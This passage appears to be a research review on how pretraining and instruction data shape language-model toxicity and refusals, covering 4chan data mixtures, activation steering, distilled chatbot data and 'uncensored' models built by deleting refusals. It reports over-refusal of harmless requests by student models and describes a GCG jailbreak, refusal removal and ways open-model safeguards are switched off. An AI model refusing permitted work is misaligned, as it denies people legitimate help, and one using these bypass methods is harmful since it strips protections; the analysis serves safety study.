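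Toxicity after DPO was lowest with 10% 4chan data and higher again at 20%. The RealToxicityPrompts score was 19.9 with 5% 4chan, 13.0 with 10%, 13.2 with 15% and 16.0 with 20%. About 60% of the gain came from the first 5%, and a lightly filtered corpus such as GPT-2's may already contain nearly that much toxic text. C4 is unusually clean, so a developer who filters lightly might gain much less by adding forum posts.

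The prompt for respectful, unbiased text lowered the 4chan model's RealToxicityPrompts score by 21 points without changing any weights. The clean model's score stayed almost the same.

### What activation steering costs

Activation steering suppresses a concept while the model is writing. Li and colleagues used a version called inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of selected attention heads away from the toxicity direction at each token. They steered 30 heads at three strengths:

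| Steering | ToxiGen, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

At every steering strength, the 4chan model is less toxic than the clean model, but the same strength also damages it more. Strong steering raises its loss on ordinary text by 0.61, so it gives a typical token e^−0.61, or 54%, of the probability it gave before, compared with 76% for the clean model. Some of the 4chan model's very low toxicity under strong steering could come from writing worse text.

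Comparing the models at similar losses is fairer. With medium steering, the 4chan model has a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, the 4chan model has a loss of 2.65. Interpolating the clean model's results to that loss gives about 34.5 on ToxiGen and 23.9 on RealToxicityPrompts. The 4chan model scores 18 points lower on the first and about 4 points lower on the second.

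On RealToxicityPrompts, once the steering is more than weak, the two models suffer about the same collateral damage for the same reduction in toxicity. This fits poorly with the entanglement account, which predicts less damage in the model trained on toxic text. The results on ToxiGen may be better because Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen statements. If they steered with the directions those probes found, the method had an advantage on that test.

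They also tried GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to make a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. That 7.5-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, and strong steering disrupted the 4chan model so badly that it may have struggled to carry out any request. So there is little sign that 4chan text reduces harmful compliance.

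Steering also does not depend on special pretraining. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reports up to 43% less toxicity than an earlier steering method on 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts items, with no loss of general ability, in models such as Llama3-8B. Developers may also be able to make a model's representation of toxicity more distinct after pretraining. In *CausalDetox* (2026), fine-tuning for this purpose moved toxic and non-toxic inputs further apart in Llama-3-8B's activations, though the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a single attention head.

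### Toxicity or 4chan?

4chan posts differ from C4 pages in much more than toxicity. They are short, informal and full of the forum's own slang, so the models may have learned to recognise 4chan rather than abuse in general.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple formula that shows how this could work. When a corpus mixes several sources f, a model's prediction for the next token x after a context c is

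p(x | c) = Σ p(x | c, f) · p(f | c).

The model in effect infers which source it is continuing and writes to match. Suppose a continuation has a 60% chance of being toxic if the source is 4chan and 5% if it is a web page. If a rude prompt makes both sources equally likely, the chance of a toxic continuation is 32.5%. If preference training on polite answers then lowers the probability of 4chan to 2%, that chance falls to 6.1%. This reduces all the toxicity learned from the forum at once, without requiring the model to have a general concept of toxicity.

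By itself, this would lower the 4chan model's toxicity only to the clean model's level, but Li and colleagues' model went well below that. To do so, it must also have come to treat abuse on ordinary web pages as 4chan-like. That is possible, but the model would then have learned a concept broader than the forum's style. The improvement on ToxiGen also suggests a broader concept, since its machine-written statements don't read much like forum posts.

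Two further mixtures could settle whether toxicity is what matters. One would add polite posts from an equally informal forum, and the other would add the same amount of abusive text as 4chan supplied, but from many different sources. If toxicity is what matters, the polite posts should have no effect and the abusive text should work about as well as 4chan.

### Related experiments from 2025 and 2026

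Later experiments test parts of this argument but don't replicate the original study. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, researchers trained models of 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as Li and colleagues used. One model trained only on safe text. The others also trained on Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages and refusals, added from the beginning, after 20% of training, or after 60%. Under ordinary sampling, the safe-text-only base model was the least safe. The researchers present this as agreeing with Li and colleagues, but they measured harmful compliance, and their other models learned from explanations of harm rather than raw abuse.

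They also used probes, and found that safe and harmful text separated most cleanly in models that had the new material, including special tokens marking harmful text, from the start of training. Under ordinary sampling, however, the base models that got the material after 20% or 60% of training were safer. Starting early helped with Safe Beam Search, which checks for the special tokens during generation. A clear internal concept of harm may therefore help mainly when a method uses it, as steering does. It is less obvious why such a concept should help DPO.

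Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, come closer to testing the interaction with DPO. They continued pretraining a partly trained OLMo-2-1B model on 500 million tokens, making six versions, each with a different kind of text. One version was trained on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six then had the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback. After instruction tuning, the versions refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the version trained on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the one trained on the harmful scenarios.

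That supports the idea that harmful material in pretraining can change how a model responds to later training, even when tests before that training show no difference. The effect also appeared in a second model family, Pythia. But the harmful text came with criticism attached, and it helped only when it came last. The experiment also affects how to interpret the DPO result for 4chan. Li and colleagues found that training on UltraFeedback lowered toxicity, while Lu and colleagues found that it removed a large part of their models' refusals, so a model could become both politer and more willing to help with harmful requests.

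Other results favour cleaner or more positive text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes very small models trained on a corpus in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced social bias significantly, and more than removing as many harmless sentences did. This is compatible with the 4chan experiment, since the measurements came during pretraining, when Li and colleagues' toxic mixtures also looked worse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is harder to reconcile with that experiment. Even after instruction tuning and DPO, models that saw more positive writing about AI during pretraining behaved better than models that had only the later training, so the effect of pretraining persisted instead of reversing. The behaviour measured there was alignment rather than rude language, so the reversal in the 4chan experiment may be particular to toxicity.

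Developers can also rewrite toxic text before training or reduce its influence during training. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) uses Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite conversations from the same 4chan collection, with the aim of removing the toxicity while keeping useful knowledge. If Li and colleagues are right, this would also remove the examples that help a model isolate toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* leaves the text in but identifies the toxic tokens and suppresses their influence during training. It reports up to three times less toxicity than DPO and similar methods. Nobody has compared either approach with the 4chan mixture on the same model.

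### Scale and open release

Li and colleagues tested only one model size, which is too little to support their claim of a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic data. A larger model has more dimensions and usually far more training text, so it may separate toxicity from other concepts without extra examples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between the number of features, model size and entanglement needs more study, and that developers would have to find the best share of toxic text by experiment.

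Users of an open model can switch off steering, as they can Safe Beam Search, leaving a base model that is more toxic than one trained on C4 alone. DPO is harder to undo because it changes the weights. But Lee and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues cite, found that DPO bypasses the mechanism behind toxic text without removing it, and that shifting the activations can bring the toxicity back. A model with a well-isolated toxicity direction might also be easier to steer towards toxicity. Researchers could test whether the 4chan model keeps its advantage by fine-tuning both DPO models on harmless maths problems, as Maini and colleagues did with theirs, and scoring them again.

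## One base model trained on twelve instruction datasets

Li and colleagues changed the pretraining corpus and kept the later training the same. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) did the reverse, tuning pretrained base models on twelve public instruction datasets, one at a time. People had written some of the datasets, and OpenAI models had written others. The comparison shows how different teachers affect the same student, which Zephyr and Orca 2 couldn't show.

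Most of the student models became less toxic than the untuned model. Those trained on GPT-4's answers, or on chatbot conversations that users had shared, produced almost no toxic text on this test and scored lower for toxicity than ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Training and testing the students

The main base models were LLaMA 7B and 13B, from Meta's first family of open models. Wang and colleagues put every dataset into the same chat format, with speaker markers, and trained all the weights for two passes through the data. They computed the loss only on the answers, so a student model learned to write the chatbot's side of a conversation and not the user's. Abusive messages from users therefore could not make it abusive as directly as abusive answers could.

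The students had no RLHF or other preference training, and no separate safety stage. They could learn to refuse only from refusals that happened to be among the training answers. Wang and colleagues don't report how many refusals each dataset contained, and they made no effort to remove offensive content.

The toxicity test used ToxiGen prompts designed to draw hateful text, 500 for each of 14 groups. An untuned model continued the prompt until the first line break. A tuned model received the prompt in the chat format, with a request to complete it. A classifier from the ToxiGen project then labelled each output as toxic or not. The results are percentages of outputs labelled toxic, unlike the average scores on TET.

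Wang and colleagues' ToxiGen test is much harsher than the ToxiGen test in *Llama 2*. They used only the hateful prompts from ToxiGen's original set, and reported 77.3% toxic outputs for the Llama 2 7B base model. *Llama 2* reports 21.3% for the same model.

| Dataset | Source of the answers | Answer length | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 68 | 84.3 | 92.0 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
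| None (untuned) | | | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Dolly | People | 91 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| SuperNI | Existing language tasks | 39 | 85.3 | 77.3 |
| Flan V2 | Existing language tasks | 31 | 77.5 | 61.4 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 65 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 24 | 35.8 | 55.7 |
| CoT | Existing tasks with written-out reasoning | 53 | 63.0 | 43.9 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 53 | 77.2 | 41.2 |
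| Open Assistant | People | 213 | 39.2 | 5.2 |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | 358 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

(The last two columns give the percentage of toxic outputs. The lengths are averages, presumably in tokens. Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 are OpenAI models from before ChatGPT.)

### Did any dataset make the model worse?

The 13B students trained on Self-Instruct and Code-Alpaca were 6.7 and 9.4 points more toxic than the untuned model, respectively. The original GPT-3, which had no RLHF, generated the Self-Instruct data, so that student might have copied some of its teacher's toxicity. Code-Alpaca consists of programming tasks, which are an unlikely source of hate speech.

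Neither rise is strong evidence, though. A model tends to treat all the prompts about one group alike, so it is safer to treat the 7,000-prompt test as 14 observations, one per group. After training on Dolly, for example, the 7B model produced toxic text for 1.2% of the prompts about Native Americans, and the 13B model for 97.2%. With 14 observations, the standard error of Code-Alpaca's 9.4-point rise is about 6 points. At 7B, the Code-Alpaca student was slightly less toxic than the untuned model.

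The untuned model's toxicity score on these prompts was also already high, at 82.6%, so a harmful teacher could raise it by at most 17.4 points. A base model that seldom continues hateful text would be a better starting point for testing whether models copy toxicity from a teacher.

The high scores look more like the result of missing safety data. The base model extends a hateful list because that is the most likely continuation, and training on programming instructions does little to change that.

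### Same questions, different teachers

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca allow the cleanest comparison. Stanford researchers had Davinci-003 write both the instructions and the answers for Alpaca. GPT4-Alpaca uses the same instructions with new answers from GPT-4. Both datasets have 52,002 examples, and their prompts have almost the same average length. The base model, chat format and number of training passes were also the same.

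| Students | Alpaca | GPT4-Alpaca | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 63.2 | 3.9 | 59.3 |
| 13B | 58.1 | 1.2 | 56.9 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it holds for every group. The 13B GPT4-Alpaca student's worst result, 4.6% on prompts about LGBTQ people, was better than the Alpaca student's best, 13.2% on prompts about Native Americans.

Alpaca's average combines decreases in toxicity for some groups with increases for others. Training the 13B model on Alpaca cut toxic outputs about Native Americans from 100% to 13.2%, but raised those about Asian people from 39.2% to 86.8%. Training on GPT-4's answers brought both figures below 1%.

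Since the instructions were the same, the answers must have caused the difference, but it is less clear which feature of them did. GPT-4 had more safety training than Davinci-003, so it may have refused some requests or steered its answers away from insults. But its answers were also about two and a half times as long (162 against 65) and probably better written. If only a few of the 52,002 answers were refusals, a general shift in manner would be a more plausible explanation than the refusals. Removing the refusals and retraining would test this, and cutting GPT-4's answers to the length of Davinci-003's would test the effect of length.

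### Long answers and low toxicity

Answer length is a confound in the rest of the table as well. The three datasets with the longest answers, ShareGPT, Open Assistant and GPT4-Alpaca, produced the three least toxic 13B students. The other nine datasets average under 100 tokens per answer, and their students all produced toxic text more than 40% of the time.

Answer length could plausibly affect toxicity. A student model trained on brief answers may treat a hateful list as a task and supply the next item, while one trained on long conversational replies is more likely to comment on what the user has sent. But length can't explain everything, because among the nine datasets with short answers, longer answers did not go with lower toxicity. Dolly has the longest answers of the nine and Code-Alpaca the second longest, and both left the 13B model about as toxic as before or more so.

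The low-toxicity students also did best on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of Davinci-003. At 13B, ShareGPT's student won 70.5% of the comparisons, GPT4-Alpaca's 63.1% and Open Assistant's 58.1%, while no other single-dataset student won more than 22%. Their low toxicity therefore didn't come from refusing everything. However, win rates had a 0.96 correlation with the number of different tokens in the answers, so they again partly reflect length.

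The datasets also differ in size, from 15,011 examples in Dolly to 210,311 in Baize. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) controls for this by cutting Alpaca to the size of Dolly, at 14,624 examples each, though it starts from models that were already instruction-tuned. Size was not decisive in the Wang experiment, where Baize, the largest dataset, did far worse than GPT4-Alpaca, which is a quarter of its size.

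### A safe teacher is not enough

Baize is the exception among the datasets from newer chatbots. Its creators had ChatGPT hold conversations with itself. Models trained on it produced toxic text for 77.2% of prompts at 7B and 41.2% at 13B, compared with 5.5% and 2.5% for models trained on ShareGPT, which consists of conversations that users shared online.

The likely reason is that some real users ask chatbots for offensive or dangerous things, so their conversations show how the chatbot declines. Such requests are less likely to come up when a chatbot talks to itself. A model can therefore learn from a teacher with extensive safety training and pick up very little of that training if the conversations contain nothing the teacher would refuse. This is a guess, because nobody counted the refusals in Baize and ShareGPT, and the two datasets also differ in answer length.

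Instruction data doesn't have to come from a chatbot to reduce toxicity. Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, cut the 13B model's toxic outputs to 5.2%, almost as low as ShareGPT did. It was much less effective at 7B, where 39.2% of outputs remained toxic, while GPT4-Alpaca and ShareGPT worked well at both sizes. Dolly, which employees of the software company Databricks wrote, barely helped at 13B. So the content of the answers matters more than whether people or machines wrote them.

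Data from GPT-4 and from shared chatbot conversations lowered toxicity most, while the code data didn't help. Data from older OpenAI models ranged from fairly helpful to useless. Unnatural Instructions, which Davinci-002 wrote, lowered the 7B model's score by about 50 points, although its answers are the shortest in the table.

### Students less toxic than their teachers

On the same prompts, ChatGPT produced toxic text 27.7% of the time and GPT-4 10.6%. The student models trained on ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca had much lower rates at both sizes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the students learned to refuse too readily, turning down anything even mildly toxic, whereas OpenAI's models balance refusal against helpfulness.

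Another test in the same paper offers some support. TruthfulQA asks questions about common misconceptions and measures, among other things, how often a model gives an informative answer instead of hedging or declining. The figures for the 7B students are:

| Model | Informative answers |
|---|---|
| Untuned LLaMA 7B | 96.7% |
| Trained on Alpaca | 98.8% |
| Trained on GPT4-Alpaca | 84.2% |
| Trained on ShareGPT | 76.4% |
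| ChatGPT | 96.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% |

The model trained on ShareGPT gave uninformative answers to almost a quarter of these questions, about six times ChatGPT's rate. This is what one would expect if the model had learned from ChatGPT to decline questions, but not when to decline them. A more direct test would give the student models harmless requests about the same 14 groups, such as summarising the history of antisemitic propaganda for a school lesson, and count the refusals.

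Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This could produce part of the gap without any excess caution. Suppose a teacher refuses 72% of hateful prompts, depending on their wording. A student that can't learn these distinctions might start its answer to every such prompt with "Sorry" with a probability of 0.72. Under greedy decoding, it would then refuse all of them. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities would instead make it refuse about as often as its teacher. Repeating the test with random sampling would show how much of the gap comes from the decoding method.

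The teachers' scores are also less certain than the students'. ChatGPT's and GPT-4's results for each group are all whole percentages, while the students' come in steps of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that Wang and colleagues tested the teachers on only about 100 prompts per group. A few groups account for much of the toxicity. ChatGPT produced toxic text for 84% of the prompts about women and 78% of those about people with physical disabilities, but for none of those about Native Americans. GPT-4 did worst on prompts about women (61%) and Chinese people (31%).

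At 7B, the students had weak spots similar to their teachers'. ShareGPT's student did worst on prompts about women (26.0%) and physical disability (21.6%), as ChatGPT did. GPT4-Alpaca's did worst on prompts about Chinese people (14.6%) and women (9.8%), as GPT-4 did. The students may have inherited the gaps in their teachers' refusals. But the 7B Open Assistant model, which had no chatbot teacher, also did badly on prompts about women (72.0%). Perhaps those prompts are less obviously hateful, so any model is less likely to refuse them. The similarity to GPT-4 had also largely disappeared in the 13B GPT4-Alpaca student, though its toxicity was so low that there was little to compare.

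### What a near-zero score can hide

Wang and colleagues' ToxiGen prompts are lists of hateful statements about a group, many of them only implicitly hateful. A student model can learn to refuse these without learning to refuse much else. Wang and colleagues did not test their students on other harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email, so we can't infer from the GPT4-Alpaca student's score of 1.2% whether it would write one.

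Other models show how far apart the two behaviours can be. In *MixtureVitae* (2025), researchers trained four models in the same way on different pretraining corpora. They tested them on ToxiGen and on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions:

| Pretraining corpus | Toxic outputs on ToxiGen | Harmful compliance on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 8.1% | 86.9% |
| Comma | 9.0% | 92.1% |
| Nemotron-HQ-CC | 10.2% | 85.8% |
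| Common Corpus (English) | 12.8% | 70.6% |

All four models had low toxicity scores but still carried out most harmful instructions. The model with the highest toxicity score complied least. These models differ in their pretraining rather than their instruction data, so they aren't evidence about distillation.

Researchers still train on the datasets that Wang and colleagues compared, though some now test instead whether models comply with harmful requests. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) uses Alpaca and Dolly for training and three collections of such requests for testing. One collection, DirectHarm4, has 100 requests on each of four topics: malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation.

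### Mixtures and other base models

Wang and colleagues also trained the 13B model on a mixture of Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant, none of which came from a chatbot. Its toxicity score was 76.9%, much worse than with Open Assistant alone, which made up about 14% of the examples in the mixture. When they added GPT4-Alpaca, ShareGPT and Code-Alpaca, the score fell to 0.1%, although Code-Alpaca by itself had not reduced toxicity at all. They named the models trained on this larger mixture Tülu.

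The same mixture had very different effects on different base models of about the same size:

| Base model | Tokens in pretraining | Untuned | After the Tülu mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 85.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 77.3 | 39.9 |
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 83.3 | 53.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 82.7 | 56.9 |

The untuned models were all about equally toxic, so their toxicity before tuning did not predict their toxicity afterwards. Llama 2 was the least toxic before tuning but ended up nearly four times as toxic as the first LLaMA. Llama 2 was also more toxic at 13B, at 18.7% compared with 0.1% for LLaMA. OPT and Pythia were pretrained on far less text, which may have made them slower to learn the teachers' behaviour, but this can't explain Llama 2's toxicity, because it was pretrained on the most text. Pretraining clearly matters here, but not in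 the way we would expect if the differences came from how clean the corpus was.

Some of the difference may be due to chance in individual training runs. More than half of the LLaMA 7B student's remaining toxicity came from prompts about Native Americans, on which it produced toxic text 75.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, which would show whether such high rates for one group recur.

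With the revised instruction mixture in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the follow-up to Tülu, toxic outputs fell to 7.0% for Llama 2 7B and 1.7% for Llama 2 13B. Changing the instruction data thus removed most of the toxicity that the first mixture had left in the same base models.

### Learning the teacher's manner

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied models trained to imitate ChatGPT. They collected about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an existing research dataset and 10,000 examples from public channels where people used ChatGPT bots. They trained GPT-2, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on varying amounts of this data. As in the Tülu experiments, the students learned only from written answers, without RLHF.

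The students became less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts as they were trained on more ChatGPT data. This strengthens the case that chatbot data lowers toxicity, because the prompts are ordinary web sentences rather than hateful lists, and the outputs were scored by Perspective instead of the ToxiGen classifier. Testing several amounts of data also helps, since a real effect should grow with the amount. But the experiment didn't include a comparison with an equal amount of human-written conversation, so it can't separate ChatGPT's influence from that of chat training in general.

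Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to the students learning to decline as ChatGPT does. They see this as part of a wider pattern, in which a student picks up its teacher's style but not its knowledge:

| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | Student with most data | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Uses a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
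| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The ChatGPT column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same question. The 13B student's score on a test of factual questions fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

This helps explain over-learned refusal. If a student model learns to decline the way it learns to write lists, it may decline any prompt that looks like the ones its teacher declined, even if the request is harmless. It might also fail to decline a harmful request that looks unfamiliar. Gudibande and colleagues recommend imitation as a way to avoid paying for expensive training data, given a strong enough base model. Their toxicity result supports that recommendation for everyday rudeness, but they did not test whether someone could deliberately get past an imitated refusal.

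### A 2025 comparison finds the opposite

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, trained a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on some of the same data. Their main interest was whether garbled instructions make a model more robust, but they also trained on the original versions and ran ToxiGen with the same kind of classifier:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B (2023) | Llama 3.1 8B (2025) |
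|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Dolly | 72.1 | 87.4 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 3.9 | 91.1 |

In 2023, GPT-4's answers nearly eliminated toxic output. In 2025, the same dataset slightly raised it.

One difference is that Alajrami and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also made one pass through the data instead of two, at half the learning rate. But LoRA doesn't prevent the drop. *Camels in a Changing Climate* used a version of it on Llama 2, and toxic outputs still fell to 14.7% at 7B and to zero at 13B. The 2025 training was also enough to have some effect, since training on GPT4-Alpaca raised the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 33.5% to 60.2%.

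The format of the test prompts is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues tested their student models with prompts in the chat format used in training. Alajrami and colleagues don't say whether they did the same. A tuned model given a list of hateful statements without the markers that open a user's turn may continue the list, as a base model would. If so, the student models' refusals depend on a format that anyone running an open model can leave out.

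Scores for fully trained chat models are just as sensitive to the set-up. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gave toxic responses to between 34% and 40% of ToxiGen prompts. The 2.5% score for a 2023 LLaMA with some ShareGPT training does not show that it is safer than these models, because the two papers ran different tests.

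Researchers could check the effect of the chat format without training anything. *Tulu 3* (2024), which covers a later model in the Tülu series, started from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model and released a copy after each stage of training: instruction tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. Running ToxiGen on each copy with and without the chat format would show how much of the low toxicity depends on the format, and whether the later stages reduce that dependence.

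## Distilled data with refusals removed or low-toxicity answers selected

LLaMA was far less toxic after training on GPT-4's answers than after training on Davinci-003's answers to the same questions, but Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4's refusals or its milder language made the difference. Some developers have since deleted the refusals from chatbot data, and some researchers have kept only the least toxic of several answers. Keeping the least toxic answers greatly reduced toxicity in a well-controlled experiment. The evidence that deleting refusals makes a model more toxic is much weaker, because the comparison people cite changed too many things at once.

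### How developers made "uncensored" datasets

In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford explains how he made several open chat models meant to refuse as little as possible. Open chatbots had learned to refuse from the refusals in the ChatGPT data they were trained on. Hartford deleted as many refusals and "biased answers" as he could find, kept everything else, and repeated the original training.

Hartford's main example is WizardLM, a chatbot trained on about 70,000 instructions with answers from ChatGPT. He adapted a script that others had written to remove refusals from Vicuna's data, ran it on WizardLM's, and tuned LLaMA 7B on the remainder for three passes, following the WizardLM developers' procedure as closely as he could. He published the result under a name ending in "unfiltered", which is confusing because the dataset had been filtered. Nobody added abuse to it, but Hartford deliberately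 produced the lack of safety data described earlier.

He agrees that a public chatbot should refuse to explain bomb-making, but gives several reasons for wanting models that don't refuse:

- ChatGPT's answers reflect American culture and, in his view, progressive politics, and other groups should be able to have models that suit them.
- Refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it.
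- People should control the software on their own computers.
- Anyone who wants to add different values needs a model without built-in ones to start from.

Some of the refusals he deleted were plainly mistaken. In one, the user set a puzzle about hiding the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations, and the chatbot declined to assist with espionage. Removing the "biased answers" is harder to defend. A commenter on the post argued that a script can find refusals fairly easily, but a person has to decide what counts as bias and may just replace one bias with another.

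In its model card for an uncensored WizardLM, Cognitive Computations presents the model as a starting point to which others can add alignment separately, and warns that it has no guardrails. According to the card for a later version, *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b*, no model is truly uncensored, because LLaMA has ethical leanings of its own. If so, deleting refusals leaves more of the model's behaviour to pretraining rather than making the model neutral.

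Hartford tested his model by asking it for obscene insults, which ChatGPT refuses to write. He reports that his model was much more compliant, but gives no toxicity scores. Scoring the original WizardLM 7B and his version on the same toxicity test would be a nearly ideal experiment, since they share a base model, a training procedure and most of their data. A third model, trained after deleting the same number of examples at random, would show whether any difference came from removing the refusals or just from using a smaller dataset.

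### A test of swearing

The comparison people cite comes from Jain, Saifullah and colleagues (2023), who wanted a toxicity test that didn't depend on Perspective. In *Bring Your Own Data!*, they added swear words to the end of Wikipedia sentences and used these as prompts. They measured the share of a model's continuations that contained a word from a public list of obscenities, and subtracted the share of prompts that did. The results tracked Perspective's scores closely, but the test measures only explicit swearing, so a politely worded racist reply would pass.

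WizardLM 7B produced more profanity than a model, apparently Vicuna 7B, that was trained on a filtered version of ShareGPT. Jain and colleagues attribute this to WizardLM's training data, which they describe as an uncensored version of ShareGPT containing toxic content. They don't say how much toxic content the data contained.

That description doesn't fit the uncensored WizardLM documented by Hartford and Cognitive Computations. Its data came from WizardLM's own instruction set, not from ShareGPT, and its makers mention only removing answers. Jain and colleagues list the model as "WizardLM-7B", so they may have tested the original release, whose data still contained refusals. If so, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of uncensoring.

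Even if the experiment used the uncensored release, the two chatbots were trained on different questions as well as different answers. Instructions written to make a chatbot more capable probably include fewer hostile messages than ShareGPT, and so fewer examples of how to respond to them, even before refusals are removed. The two teams' training procedures may also have differed. WizardLM's extra swearing could therefore come from toxic text, missing refusals or a lack of hostile messages in the data, and the experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

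The test results also seem to depend on details of the prompt. Averaged over the models, sentences ending in two swear words drew more profanity than those ending in three. Jain and colleagues compared six instruction-tuned models with their base versions and found no difference on average, whereas most of the datasets Wang and colleagues tried reduced hateful text.

### How much toxic text there is in chatbot logs

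If uncensored models are more toxic, toxic text in the logs is probably not the main reason, because there is little of it. Of the million chatbot conversations that Luong and colleagues searched, 0.66% opened with a reply that HateBERT scored as hateful. At that rate, a dataset of 70,000 examples would contain about 460 hateful answers. Deleting 5,000 refusals from it would remove almost all the refusals but raise the share of hateful answers only from 0.66% to 0.71%.

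The 0.66% rate covers only the first reply in each conversation, and HateBERT detects hate rather than swearing or sexual text. Rates also depend heavily on how people collected the conversations. In data collected by deliberately provoking a chatbot, close to half the answers can be harmful, even among those that people preferred.

### Safety examples in Anthropic's preference data

One such collection is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Jain and colleagues suspect that it is why MPT-Instruct, one of the models they tested, swore less than its base model. To build the dataset, Anthropic had workers chat with its language models, asking for advice or assistance in the helpful part and trying to get harmful replies in the harmless part. At each step, the workers saw two replies and chose the more helpful one or, in the harmless part, marked the more harmful one.

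Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, trained three older models on three versions of this data. The full version had 160,800 examples, and the helpful-only version had 118,263. The third version, which they call filtered, dropped every example whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "gay". This filter removed 4% of the examples and did not screen for toxicity. Each model learned to imitate the preferred replies, then had two passes of DPO.

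Language models wrote all the replies, and people only ranked them. Because all three versions draw on the same collection, the experiment tests the effect of safety examples, not of a safer or more toxic teacher.

All figures below are percentages. The toxicity figures are toxicity probabilities on RealToxicityPrompts over 25 continuations, scored by a classifier other than Perspective. The refusal figures come from XSTest.

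| Model | Training data | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Refused unsafe requests | Refused safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 54 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 16 | 4 | 61.2 | 33.7 |
| GPT-2 large | No identity terms | 24 | 2 | 49.2 | 23.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 65 | 13 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 44 | 7 | 44.2 | 16.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | No identity terms | 46 | 8 | 39.3 | 17.2 |
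| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 60 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 49 | 8 | 62.5 | 26.0 |
| OPT 2.7B | No identity terms | 52 | 8 | 59.3 | 21.4 |

Adding the harmless part made every model less toxic and far more likely to refuse, but the two effects were only loosely related. GPT-2 and OPT refused unsafe requests about equally often afterwards, but GPT-2's toxicity on toxic prompts fell by 38 points and OPT's by only 11. Chehbouni and colleagues don't give scores for the untuned models, so it's unclear from the table whether helpful-only training made them worse or had no effect.

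The researchers had expected the version without identity terms to make models less toxic on non-toxic prompts and more toxic on toxic ones. Only GPT-2 followed this pattern. For Pythia and OPT, the two versions gave nearly the same results, which isn't surprising because they shared 96% of their examples. The filtering had a clearer effect on refusals of harmless requests that name a group. The GPT-2 model trained on the full data refused 92% of such requests containing "African American" and 20% of those containing "older". Refusals fell for almost every term after the filtering.

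### Harmful answers that people preferred

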